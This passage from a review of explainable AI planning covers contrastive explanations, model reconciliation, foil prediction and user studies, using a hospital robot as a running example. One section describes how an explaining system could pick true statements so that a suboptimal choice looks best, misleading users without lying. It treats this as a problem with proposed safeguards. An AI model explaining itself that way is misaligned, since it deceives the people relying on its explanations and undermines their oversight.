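Miller's contrastive version applies the same conditions to a pair of lists, one for what was the case and one for what the foil would have needed:

1. In every situation the listener considers possible, the fact is true and the foil is false.
2. The pair is a contrastive cause in every one of those situations where its first list is true. Miller uses the variant that may contain superfluous events.
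3. No smaller pair meets the second condition.
4. The listener is initially unsure of both lists.

In one of his examples, a planner chooses action 1 because goal 1 is set and goal 2 is not. Someone asks why it didn't choose action 2, which serves goal 2. Choosing action 2 would have required goal 2 to be set instead of goal 1, so there are two differences to explain. If the person asking already knows that goal 1 is set, the explanation is only that goal 2 is not.

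The requirement that the explainee be unsure of both lists seems too strict. She only needs to be unaware of the difference between them. Miller imagines a person who asks why the arthropod program output "unknown" for one picture but "spider" for another. The answer is that the first animal has seven legs and the second has eight. Miller acknowledges that she could have worked out the eight legs from the label "spider", but he keeps them in the answer as a contrast to the seven.

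In another example, a planner performs a preparatory action, and someone asks why it didn't go straight to the main action. She knows the goal and the conditions for the main action, but not whether one of those conditions is true. Since the planner didn't perform the main action, she can infer that the condition is false, so Miller concludes that she doesn't need an explanation. That is true of a perfect reasoner, but a person who has just asked the question probably hasn't drawn that inference, and a program that stayed silent would be unhelpful.

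A larger gap concerns people who are wrong rather than unsure. Suppose the visitor is certain that Ann is in her office. Ann's absence, the true reason for the agent's choice, is then false in every situation the visitor considers possible, so it fails EX4 and doesn't count as an explanation for her. The definition can describe how an answer narrows down what someone considers possible, but not how it corrects a false belief, even though people often ask why because they believe something false.

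### Correcting the listener's model

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, start with the mistaken listener. Earlier planners explained a plan by their own model alone, which the paper calls a "soliloquy". In *model reconciliation*, the system holds two models: its own and an estimate of the user's. Each lists the starting facts, the goals, and what every action needs, changes and costs. The system's plan is the cheapest one in its own model but not in the user's. An explanation is a set of corrections that bring parts of the user's model into line with the system's. It is *complete* if

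C(π*, M̂) = C*(M̂),

where π* is the plan, M̂ is the user's model after the corrections, C(π*, M̂) is the plan's cost in that model, and C*(M̂) is the cost of the cheapest plan there.

Suppose that on another errand the hospital robot takes the main corridor, which takes 9 minutes. A nurse thinks it could have taken a 5-minute shortcut through the courtyard, but the courtyard is closed. She also thinks the lift route takes 12 minutes, when it takes 15. The table shows how she would rank the routes after each possible correction to her model.

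| Correction | Corridor | Shortcut | Lift | Best route in her model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 | 12 | Shortcut |
| Lift only | 9 | 5 | 15 | Shortcut |
| Shortcut only | 9 | Closed | 12 | Corridor |
| Both | 9 | Closed | 15 | Corridor |

The explanation "The courtyard is closed" is enough. The nurse is still wrong about the lift, but that doesn't affect her view of the robot's choice.

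The corridor has to be better than every alternative in her model, including ones she didn't ask about. If she believed the lift took 7 minutes, a complete explanation would have to correct that too. But if she asked only about the shortcut, telling her it was closed would still answer her question. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) draws this distinction between methods that leave the foil implicit and those that take it from the user.

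### Minimal and monotonic explanations

A *minimally complete explanation* is the smallest set of corrections that makes the plan optimal in the user's model. The program searches for it by trying single corrections to that model, then pairs and so on, checking each time whether the plan has become optimal.

A minimal explanation can stop working when the user learns something else that is true. Suppose the lift ride takes 3 minutes, but the robot has to wait 10 minutes for a porter to operate the lift. The nurse thinks the ride takes 12 minutes and doesn't know about the wait. After hearing that the courtyard is closed, she accepts the robot's choice of the corridor. The next day, a colleague tells her that the ride takes 3 minutes. She now thinks the lift would have saved 6 minutes, so the robot's choice looks wrong to her again.

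An explanation is *monotonic* if the plan stays optimal whatever further corrections she receives from the system's model. Here the smallest such explanation consists of the closure and the wait. Once she knows about the wait, the lift takes 22 minutes in her model, or 13 if she also learns the true length of the ride, and the corridor is the better choice either way. The program finds this explanation by working in the opposite direction. It starts with its own model, introduces her errors one by one, and looks for the largest group of errors it can safely leave uncorrected, which here contains only the length of the ride.

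Chakraborti and colleagues use the example of the Fetch robot, which must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. A user who knows neither requirement sees no point in the tuck. The minimal explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm. If she later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, she will expect a separate action to lower it. The monotonic explanation is that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers it.

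The researchers tested the method by randomly deleting conditions and effects from a planner's model and treating the result as the user's model. In eight problems with ten differences between the models, minimal explanations contained one to three corrections and monotonic ones contained one to five. In four delivery problems with only five differences, both kinds needed four or five corrections. Finding a minimal explanation can also take too long. For one problem about stacking blocks, it took 18 seconds with three differences, 109 seconds with five, and almost two hours with ten. No people took part in this test, and real misconceptions are unlikely to resemble random deletions.

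Several explanations may tie for smallest. *The Emerging Landscape* reports that users value corrections differently even when they are equivalent under the theory, so the number of corrections is at best a rough measure of how well an explanation suits a person.

### An uncertain user and a mistaken robot

Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the program has an exact copy of the user's model, in the same formal language as its own. They acknowledge that a program would normally have to learn this model, and suggest that future systems consider several possible models and narrow them down in dialogue.

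Suppose the robot can't tell whether the nurse thinks the courtyard is open or knows that it is closed but thinks the lift takes 6 minutes. It can give both corrections, though she will already know one of them. It can correct the error it considers more likely and risk missing the one she has. Or it can ask which route she expected. If it gives several corrections, monotonic explanations are safer to combine because adding a true correction can't invalidate them, whereas it can invalidate a minimal explanation, as the length of the lift ride did.

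The user may also be right and the robot wrong. Krarup and colleagues contrast model reconciliation, in which the system changes the user's model, with their own method, in which the user adds constraints to the system's problem. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, allow corrections in both directions. Their robot is an arm mounted on a wheelchair for people with severe motor impairments, and it has no model of the user in advance. When she asks why it can't do something, a language model compares her question with the robot's own records:

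1. If the robot's database doesn't contain the object, the program tells her that the robot doesn't know it.
2. If the robot can already perform the action, the program tells her so. Besch and colleagues call this a *false divergence*, because the question suggests a disagreement that doesn't exist.
3. If the robot knows the object but hasn't located it in the room, the program reports that.
4. If some condition for the action is unmet, such as having to grasp a bottle before pouring from it, the program names the condition. Otherwise it tells her that the robot hasn't learned the action.

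She can then object. If the program reports that a drawer is already open and she replies that it is closed, the program updates the robot's records. If the robot has missed an object, the program may suggest moving the wheelchair to give the camera a better view.

Besch and colleagues ran this program three times on each of 40 recorded situations. It was right about missing objects every time and about unmet conditions roughly 79% of the time, and about 78% of its recovery suggestions were right. A model given only the photograph and a general description did considerably worse, so the program needed the robot's records as well as common sense. Many mistakes came from labels such as "ikea_bagganas", the product name of a kitchen cabinet, which the language model sometimes misread as a bag. Adding a short dictionary of such terms raised the score for unmet conditions to 92%.

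One of the researchers judged the answers, and so did the language model that had produced them. The two agreed closely, but neither is independent, and there has been no user study yet. The program also answers only "why can't you?" questions. Explaining why the robot preferred one available option to another is future work.

### What a foil reveals

Besch's program can work without a model of the user because the user's question contains part of one. Miller, following earlier philosophers, describes the foil as a "window" into the questioner's mental model. If the nurse asks why the robot didn't take the shortcut, she probably knows of it, thinks the robot could have taken it, and expects it to be better in some way.

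But several different beliefs can lead to the same question.

| Why the nurse asks about the shortcut | What she needs to hear |
|---|---|
| She thinks the courtyard is open | It is closed |
| She knows the gate is locked but thinks the robot has a key | It doesn't have one |
| She wants to keep the robot away from patients sleeping near the corridor | It compares routes only by time |
| She knows the courtyard is closed and is checking the robot's map | The map marks it as closed |

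"The courtyard is closed" is true in every case, but it fully answers only the first nurse and reassures the last. The nurse who wants quiet corridors judges routes by different criteria from the robot's. She has no false belief about the routes, and the program could keep correcting her beliefs about the building without addressing this difference. Krarup and colleagues note that one could treat preferences as part of the model, which would make "the robot counts only minutes" a correction like any other. The nurse would then understand the choice, but she might still think it was a bad one.

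The foil also doesn't show how sure the explainee is, or what else she is wrong about. Someone who mistakenly believes there is a fast lift may not mention it until the program has ruled out the shortcut.

### Estimating and asking

Before it answers, a program can estimate what a person already knows from her job, her earlier questions or what most users know. This takes none of her time. But a poor estimate produces an irrelevant or condescending answer, and she may not realise that a better one was available.

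Finding out in conversation what the explainee knows avoids some of these errors. Katharina Rohlfing and colleagues argued in 2021 that the two sides construct an explanation together, with the explainer watching for signs of understanding and adjusting as it goes. Sokol and Flach likewise describe explanation as a two-way process in which people can question and customise what they receive. But people can't report a gap they aren't aware of, so the nurse won't mention that she is wrong about the courtyard.

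In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose *agentic interpretability*, in which a language model actively helps a person understand it over several turns, using a representation of what she knows and finds confusing. This representation may be just the earlier conversation or an explicit map of her stated knowledge. Kim and colleagues argue that without one, the model would have to rely on luck or very long answers, and the user would have to keep reminding it of gaps in her knowledge, such as never having studied string theory. They measure success by whether she understands the model better, not just by whether she completes a task.

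This is a research proposal, and its examples are hypothetical. It would also be hard to evaluate, because the person's replies help determine what the model explains next, so no two people receive the same explanation. Researchers could use language models in place of people for some tests, as Kim and colleagues suggest, but these stand-ins may benefit from explanations far more than people do.

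A program that records its guesses explicitly can revise them. *Mind Modeling* (Gena, 2026) describes an assistive robot that checks on an elderly man. When he hesitates and doesn't mention his medication, the robot keeps three hypotheses instead of simply recording that he is bad at taking it. The hypotheses, each with a level of confidence, are that he believes he has already taken it, that he is unsure or has forgotten, and that he is avoiding the subject. The robot then asks him a tentative question and updates the hypotheses when he replies.

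The same approach would work for the nurse. Suppose the robot starts with a 60% probability that she thinks the courtyard is open, 20% that she wants quiet corridors, 10% that she thinks the robot has a key, and 10% that she is checking its map. It tells her that the courtyard is closed, and she replies, "I know." Her reply rules out the first possibility. If the other three make that reply equally likely, the robot divides each of their probabilities by their total of 0.4, which gives 50% for the quiet corridors and 25% for each of the other two. The robot should now address the noise, or ask. Gena's framework doesn't specify how to compute such updates, and the paper doesn't test it on people.

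### Choosing which truths to tell

A program that knows what a person believes can also work out which true statements will persuade her, and it could leave her with a false impression without telling her anything false. Some selection is unavoidable and even desirable. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that doctors give patients less detail than they give other doctors, and that schools teach Newton's physics before Einstein's. The problem is that model reconciliation searches for corrections that make the system's decision look right, and someone defending a bad decision would search for the same thing.

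Suppose the lift actually takes 8 minutes, and the robot took the 9-minute corridor because its planner stopped at the first acceptable route. The nurse still believes that the lift takes 12 minutes and that the courtyard is open. If the robot truthfully tells her that the courtyard is closed, the corridor becomes the best route in her model. She then believes that the robot made the best choice, even though the lift was faster according to its own data.

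Chakraborti and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the plan is optimal in the system's own model. Without that assumption, the search for a minimal explanation would still return the closed courtyard. Requiring a monotonic explanation would prevent this. If the nurse also learned the true time for the lift, the corridor would no longer be the best route, so no monotonic explanation exists, and the program would have to tell her that the lift was faster.

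Monotonicity doesn't help when several true reasons would each be enough. Perhaps the courtyard gate is locked, and the robot is also too wide for it because the hospital bought a cheaper model. Either fact rules out the shortcut, and still does after the nurse learns the other. A program that had learned which answers people accept most readily might always cite the lock. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) adds a speaker to Halpern and Pearl's listener and models their exchange on ordinary conversation, where people draw conclusions from what a speaker chooses to mention. Told only about the lock, the nurse would conclude that unlocking the gate would let the robot through. The designer could avoid this by fixing the rule for choosing among reasons in advance, without regard to which one pleases the listener, and having the program mention any other obstacle that would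 remain if the cited one were removed.

Researchers have proposed further safeguards, mostly without testing them. Chakraborti and colleagues require every correction to agree with the system's own model, and warn that a planner could otherwise deceive people with explanations it has marked as false. Gena lists over-interpretation, invasion of privacy and unwarranted confidence as risks of recording what a user thinks. The proposed remedies are to state how uncertain each guess is, revise guesses cautiously, show users what the system has inferred about them and why, and let them contest it.

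These measures assume that the system cooperates. Kim and colleagues accept that their approach may be unsuitable for a model that deceives its users, and for high-stakes uses they recommend methods that inspect the network. They also suggest that researchers question a model while altering its internal state, and compare its account with what the alteration does.

Tailoring also makes explanations harder to compare, since two nurses may receive different reasons for the same trip. Kim and colleagues suggest ending a conversation with a written summary that others can check. A planner could attach the complete list of differences between its model and its estimate of the user's model. Chakraborti and colleagues consider this list too long to serve as the explanation, but a nurse or an auditor could use it to see what the short answer left out.

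## Choosing the foil and the level: experiments with people

Fitting an explanation to a person means guessing what she expected and what she already knows. Only experiments with people can show whether these guesses help. Such experiments can measure whether people like an explanation, trust the system more, understand it better, make better decisions with its help, or get better at deciding without it. Results often differ from one measure to another, so success on one is weak evidence of success on the others.

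### Counterfactuals and the feeling of understanding

In 2023, Greta Warren and colleagues tested explanations for a program that predicts whether a driver is over the legal alcohol limit. Some participants read counterfactuals, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk less. Others read matching causal explanations, such as that he was over the limit because he had drunk a lot. Participants who read counterfactuals were more satisfied and more trusting. But both kinds of explanation helped participants equally in predicting the program's decisions.

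People are poor judges of their own understanding. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as helicopters, locks and zips. The ratings started high, fell after people tried to write down step by step how each device worked, and fell further after they had to answer a specific question, such as how a helicopter moves from hovering to flying forward. Rozenblit and Keil call this the illusion of explanatory depth. Someone who says she understands a program after reading an explanation may be under the same illusion. Asking her to predict the program's next decision is a better test. It showed that the volunteers who predicted a language model's answers had gained much more confidence than accuracy.

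Counterfactuals may still be better for helping people decide what to do. David Mandel and Darrin Lehman found in 1996 that when people imagine how an event could have turned out differently, they mostly think of ways to prevent it, and these often don't involve what they would call its cause. In experiments related to Warren's, counterfactuals did more than causal explanations to bring people's own decisions about driving into line with the program's recommendations. This makes sense because "if he had drunk less" describes something a driver can do.

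### Predicting the foil

People who ask "why?" often leave out the foil, as the physicians who used MYCIN did. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) try to predict the foil, so that the program can address a likely mistake before anyone asks. In their task, a person chooses the best of seven kinds of exercise for a fictional character. One character, Natalie, is 62, retired and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she enjoys group and indoor activities.

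The system has four modules:

- The *task model* supplies the fact, here the exercise that the program recommends. It scores each exercise on its intensity, how well it serves the character's goals and how well it matches her preferences. The researchers fitted the weights to the choices of an expert in kinesiology, the study of human movement.
- The *human model* supplies the foil. It scores exercises on the same aspects, but with weights fitted to 100 choices by 20 laypeople. The foil is its highest-scoring exercise other than the recommended one.
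- The *contrast module* compares the fact and the foil on each aspect, using the expert's weights, and keeps only the aspects on which they differ.
- The *presentation module* is a language model, GPT-4, which turns those differences into prose and adds common knowledge, such as that Pilates lengthens muscles.

For Natalie, the program recommends Pilates and predicts that many people would choose resistance training. The table uses made-up scores to show how the contrast module would work.

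| Aspect | Pilates | Resistance training | Advantage of Pilates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Building muscle | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Flexibility | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| Preferences | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | +2 |

The resulting explanation is that Pilates does more for flexibility, though resistance training may build more muscle. It leaves out intensity and preferences, which don't distinguish the two exercises. The calculation is much like reward decomposition, except that a second model selects the option to compare. A one-sided explanation, which Buçinca and colleagues call *unilateral*, covers intensity, goals and preferences without mentioning another exercise.

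The human model is only moderately accurate. Given two exercises, it correctly predicted a layperson's preference 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The laypeople often disagreed with one another, so a single set of weights could not have predicted all of them well.

### What five groups learned

Buçinca and colleagues tested the explanations on 628 people recruited online. Each participant chose exercises for five characters without help, then for 14 with whatever help their group received, then for five more without help. The score on the last five, adjusted for the score on the first five, measures what they had learned about the task.

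| Group | What participants saw during the middle 14 choices | Later score without help | Effect compared with no help |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | Only the character's description | 32% | – |
| One-sided | A recommendation and the reasons for it | 39% | 0.30 |
| Random foil | A comparison with an exercise picked at random | 41% | 0.40 |
| Own choice as foil | A comparison with the exercise they had just chosen | 43% | 0.47 |
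| Predicted foil | A comparison with the human model's prediction | 47% | 0.65 |

The last column gives Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. All the effects are statistically significant except the one for one-sided explanations, which was no longer significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

The main result is that people given predicted foils got 0.4 more answers right out of five than people given one-sided explanations (effect size 0.35, 95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.60). The gain is modest, but it came from a short session. While they had help, the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. People with predicted foils chose correctly 56% of the time and people with one-sided explanations 58%, compared with 31% for people without help.

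The experiment was too small to settle how much of the gain came from predicting the foil well. The advantage of predicted over random foils was 0.26 and only marginally significant (p = 0.09 after correction). By the usual formula, detecting an effect of that size with 80% probability takes about 230 people per group, and these groups had about 135 each. Buçinca and colleagues also point out that a random exercise was a fairly reasonable suggestion, since it usually met some of the character's needs. A random treatment for a hospital patient would often be absurd, so the quality of the foil might matter more there.

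People who saw the recommendation compared with their own choice learned no more than people who saw it compared with a predicted foil. This is surprising, because the program doesn't have to guess a participant's own choice, which ought to make it the ideal foil. These participants also felt less competent, less free in their choices and less connected to the program, perhaps because they were told 14 times in a row how their answer compared with the program's. They also received fewer real contrasts, because the program gave a one-sided explanation whenever a participant had already chosen the recommended exercise.

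People's feelings were not a reliable measure of their skill. How competent they felt did not correlate with how much they had learned. The score for feeling connected to the program, which included a question about trust, rose slightly with accuracy (a correlation of 0.26), but also with how often people followed wrong recommendations (0.22).

The benefit also varied with how open-minded people were. Among those who saw predicted foils, people who scored high on a test of open-minded thinking reached 52% afterwards, compared with 42% for those who scored low. Explanations built around another point of view may work best for people who already like to consider other views.

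### Wrong recommendations with good reasons

Buçinca and colleagues simulated the task model so that they could control its mistakes. It recommended the expert's choice for 10 of the 14 characters and a wrong exercise for the other four. On those four, people who had the model's help chose correctly 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without it. People followed the wrong recommendation 58% of the time whether the explanation used a predicted foil or was one-sided.

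The design of the experiment may account for this. When the recommendation was wrong, the foil was wrong too, and Buçinca and colleagues describe the foil as the worse of the two. Someone who compared them carefully would therefore choose the wrong recommendation. In real use, the person's own first thought will sometimes be right, and a comparison might help her notice that or lead her to abandon it. We can't tell from this experiment which is more likely.

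The wrong recommendations also raise a problem of faithfulness. The researchers wanted the mistakes to look plausible, so they took them from the human model. But the contrast module, as the paper describes it, always calculates its reasons from the expert's weights, so for those four characters the explanation gave reasons that had played no part in the choice. The researchers asked GPT-4 for true facts about exercise, and the paper's first author found hardly any errors in them, so readers may have learned something correct from a false account of the decision. The experiment shows that contrastive explanations can teach people about a task, but it did not test whether they teach people how the program decides.

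### A foil that nobody expected

Winikoff tested explanations generated from goal-plan trees, and his results show what can happen when the program picks the wrong foil. Participants read three scenarios about a robot that makes pancakes and three about a drone that assists in search and rescue. One group received full explanations, another contrastive ones and a third none. At the end, everyone saw both kinds of explanation for all six scenarios and reported which they preferred. Winikoff analysed 104 of the 161 responses, excluding those from people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust.

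| What the system did | Reason in the contrastive explanation | Preferred version |
|---|---|---|
| The robot took ingredients from the cupboard | All the ingredients were at home | Contrastive |
| The robot mixed them by hand | It had no mixer | Contrastive |
| The robot flipped a pancake with a spatula | It had a spatula | Full |
| The drone flew towards a charging station | It was not at the station | Full |
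| The drone handed over supplies | It was with the responder and held supplies not yet delivered | No clear preference |
| The drone flew towards the depot | It had no supplies and was not at the depot | No clear preference |

Winikoff conjectures that a contrastive explanation disappoints people who never considered its foil. In the spatula explanation, the foil was flipping the pancake by tossing it. Both ways of flipping require the first side to be ready, so the algorithm removed that reason and kept only the spatula. But someone watching the robot probably wonders why it flipped the pancake at that moment, which it did because the first side was ready. The explanation also didn't mention tossing, so a reader could not tell which question it answered.

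The same conjecture fits the drone that went to recharge, although Winikoff doesn't discuss this case. The drone had accepted a request to guide a responder, so people would presumably have expected it to do that. It didn't because its battery was low. But the program explained why the drone flew to the station *instead of charging*. A low battery is a reason for both, so the program left it out and gave only the fact that the drone was not at the station, which is true but almost useless. By contrast, the short answer worked in the mixer example, where the mixer is an obvious alternative to mixing by hand.

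The survey did not ask participants what they had expected, so the conjecture remains untested. Asking them would be easy, and it would show whether people prefer explanations whose foil matches what they expected. In the meantime, Winikoff recommends letting users state the foil themselves.

### Trust in systems that behave well

Contrastive explanations led to higher trust than full ones for both systems. On a five-point scale, median trust was 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone with contrastive explanations, and between 3 and 3.2 with full ones. People who received no explanation gave medians of 3.33 and 3.5, and their trust did not differ significantly from either other group's. Possibly, full explanations lowered trust and contrastive ones mostly did not.

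The results on confidence support the same conclusion. In two of Winikoff's scenarios, the spatula and the charging station, people who had read full explanations were less confident that the system had done what it should than people who had read nothing. These are also the two scenarios in which people preferred the full explanation when they saw both versions side by side, so people can prefer a kind of explanation that lowers their confidence in the system.

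Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations put people off. The drone's full explanation for going to recharge included the fact that it had received no new requests, which a reader might well find puzzling. Frank Kaptein and colleagues had earlier found a similar result with an app for children with diabetes, where explanations made users less likely to follow recommendations. The researchers wondered whether the explanations had told people things they already knew.

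A mismatch between the explanations and the requests may also be a simpler cause of part of the difference. As worded in the paper's supplement, two of the drone's full explanations mention a task of guiding the responder, although the request in those scenarios was to deliver supplies. The contrastive versions left that sentence out. A reader who noticed the mismatch would have had a good reason to trust the drone less, regardless of the explanation's length.

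Even without this complication, higher trust would not prove that the contrastive explanations were better. Both systems behaved sensibly in all six scenarios, so an explanation that raised trust regardless of how the system behaved would have done well. If the drone had abandoned the responder to recharge a full battery, a good explanation would have revealed this and *lowered* people's trust. A test needs scenarios where the system behaves sensibly and scenarios where it doesn't, and a good explanation should widen the gap in trust between them. Trust in both systems was also higher among people who trusted technology more in general.

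Contrastive explanations had a weaker effect on understanding. Participants reported understanding the system better with them in only one scenario, the missing mixer, and the illusion of explanatory depth makes such self-reports unreliable. Ratings of the explanations' quality and level of detail did not differ in any scenario. In a 2021 study of self-driving cars, Daniel Omeiza and colleagues found that contrastive explanations did not significantly improve understanding over plain answers to why-questions, but did make people better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss.

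### Writing for a level of education

An answer with the right foil can still be too hard or too easy for its reader. A common remedy is to tell a language model who the reader is. In *ELI-WHY*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) tested this remedy using 13,392 questions, such as why leaves change colour in the fall. They asked language models to explain the answers to adults with an elementary-school, high-school or graduate education.

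In the first study with people, participants acting as educators read GPT-4's explanations for 400 of the questions and judged which of the three audiences each one suited, without knowing the intended audience. Three people judged each explanation, and the majority decided. The majority judgement matched the intended audience only about half the time, compared with a third for random guessing. Participants judged most explanations suitable for high school, whatever the intended level.

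For comparison, the researchers searched the web for explanations of 40 questions. They took the elementary ones from a forum where people ask for simple answers, the high-school ones from blogs and general websites, and the graduate ones from research papers. These matched 79% of the time. The comparison slightly favors the human searchers, since readers can easily recognize a passage from a journal, whatever it explains. But it shows that readers can tell the levels apart when the texts really differ.

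Automatic measures suggest that this went wrong because GPT-4's explanations for different education levels overlapped heavily in difficulty. Its explanations did become longer and use rarer words for more educated readers, and the average reading-ease score, which is higher for easier texts, fell from 54 for elementary school to 46 for high school and 35 for graduates. But scores varied widely within each level, and most explanations fell between high-school and college difficulty. Two other models showed a similar pattern, and a third, a small version of DeepSeek R1, wrote at nearly the same difficulty for everyone.

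The second study asked whether explanations taught people anything. Joshi and colleagues count an explanation as informative if it introduces a concept the reader didn't know and connects it to something she did. This is a practical cousin of the idea that an explanation should change what the listener considers possible. The procedure went as follows:

1. A participant read a question and an explanation at a randomly chosen level.
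2. If it contained nothing new to her, she received one written for the next level up.
3. If it contained something new that she couldn't connect to what she knew, she received one for the next level down.
4. If it was new and she could connect it, the researchers counted it as informative.

Across the groups, the explanations from the web were about 20% more informative in relative terms. GPT-4 did worst with people who had a graduate degree in physics. Only 19% of questions had a GPT-4 explanation that was both informative and written for their level, even though the study favored GPT-4 by using only explanations that participants in the first study had judged to suit their intended audience.

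Both studies used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, and newer models may well do better. Another limit is the use of education as a stand-in for knowledge, since a physicist may know less about falling leaves than a gardener who left school early. Education is an even weaker stand-in when the questions are about a program's decisions. For example, a hospital robot can't infer from a nurse's degree whether she knows that the courtyard is closed. Joshi and colleagues also asked about the world rather than a model's own decisions, so their results concern the level of an explanation, not its faithfulness.

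### Remembering what the user has heard

A robot that meets the same people every day can keep a record of what it has told them. Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues (2025), in *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions*, built such a record for a kitchen assistant and a robot that patrols a hospital ward. After each explanation, a language model lists what the user should have learned from it, such as that obstacles can block the robot. The program stores each item with the date. When the user asks another question, it retrieves related items and estimates the probability that she still remembers them:

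P = e^(−λt),

where t is the time since she heard the item and λ sets how quickly she forgets. If P is 90% after a week, for example, it falls to about 64% after 30 days. The more likely she is to remember, the shorter the program makes its explanation.

Finding the right items in the robot's memory is difficult because the user's question alone doesn't determine what they need to know. The answer to "Why didn't you pick the apple?" may be that the robot couldn't reach the apple or that it hadn't seen it. Gebellí and colleagues therefore compared three ways of searching the memory. The table shows how much each one shortened the explanations one week later, using the same standard for what counts as related.

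| What the program searches the memory with | Reduction for a topic the user had heard about | Reduction for a new topic |
|---|---|---|
| The user's question | 35% | 32% |
| The robot's record of what happened | 46% | 26% |
| A full draft of the explanation | 39% | 3% |

Searching the memory with the question is almost useless, because the program shortens explanations of new topics nearly as much as those of familiar ones. Most of this problem is solved if the program writes a full draft first and shortens it only when it finds something related in the memory. After a month, when the user is more likely to have forgotten, the reduction for familiar topics drops to 26%.

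All the users in this test were simulated, and the main outcome was the length of the explanations in characters. The researchers read a tenth of the explanations and found them truthful, but they did not test whether a shorter version would still answer a real person's question. They were planning a long-term study with people to find out. Such a study would also have to check the assumption that people know what the robot has told them. A nurse may have been called away during the explanation, or may have misunderstood it, and the robot's memory would be the same as if she had heard and understood it all. The program already writes the full draft, so the designer could keep it and let the nurse ask for it.

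### Comparisons still to make

Buçinca and colleagues used one human model for everyone and expect individual models to work better, but their experiment didn't test this. Each participant first made five choices alone. The program could have used these to adjust the model's weights for that person, although five may be too few. A fair test would compare a foil from this adjusted model with one from the average model, and measure how many choices the program needs from a person before the difference justifies collecting them.

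Experiments should also test the foil that many programs already use, their own second choice, which requires no data about people. Buçinca and colleagues found that this foil agreed with their predicted foil about 63% of the time, but no group in their experiment received it. If people learned as much from it as from the predicted foil, most designers would have no reason to build a human model.

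A program could also ask the person for the foil, but the experiment tested this rather unfairly. Participants who supplied their own foil had to commit to an answer and then read the program's reasons for a different one. Before recommending anything, a program could instead ask which options the person is considering, and then compare them. This would separate the value of knowing the foil from the annoyance of being corrected.

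Buçinca and Winikoff also did not compare people given the reasons that had produced a decision with people given false reasons that sounded right. False reasons would be unacceptable even if the second group trusted the system as much and learned as much about the task. That result would show that measures of trust and learning can't detect false reasons, so faithfulness has to be tested first.

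The largest gap in the evidence is how these effects change over time. Buçinca's participants took their final test in the same session as their training, so their gain in skill may have faded within days, or grown if people who understood one mistake went on to avoid others. When someone uses a program for months, her expectations will change as she learns. A foil that helped in the first week may be one she would no longer consider, and a program that kept using it would be correcting a mistake she no longer makes.
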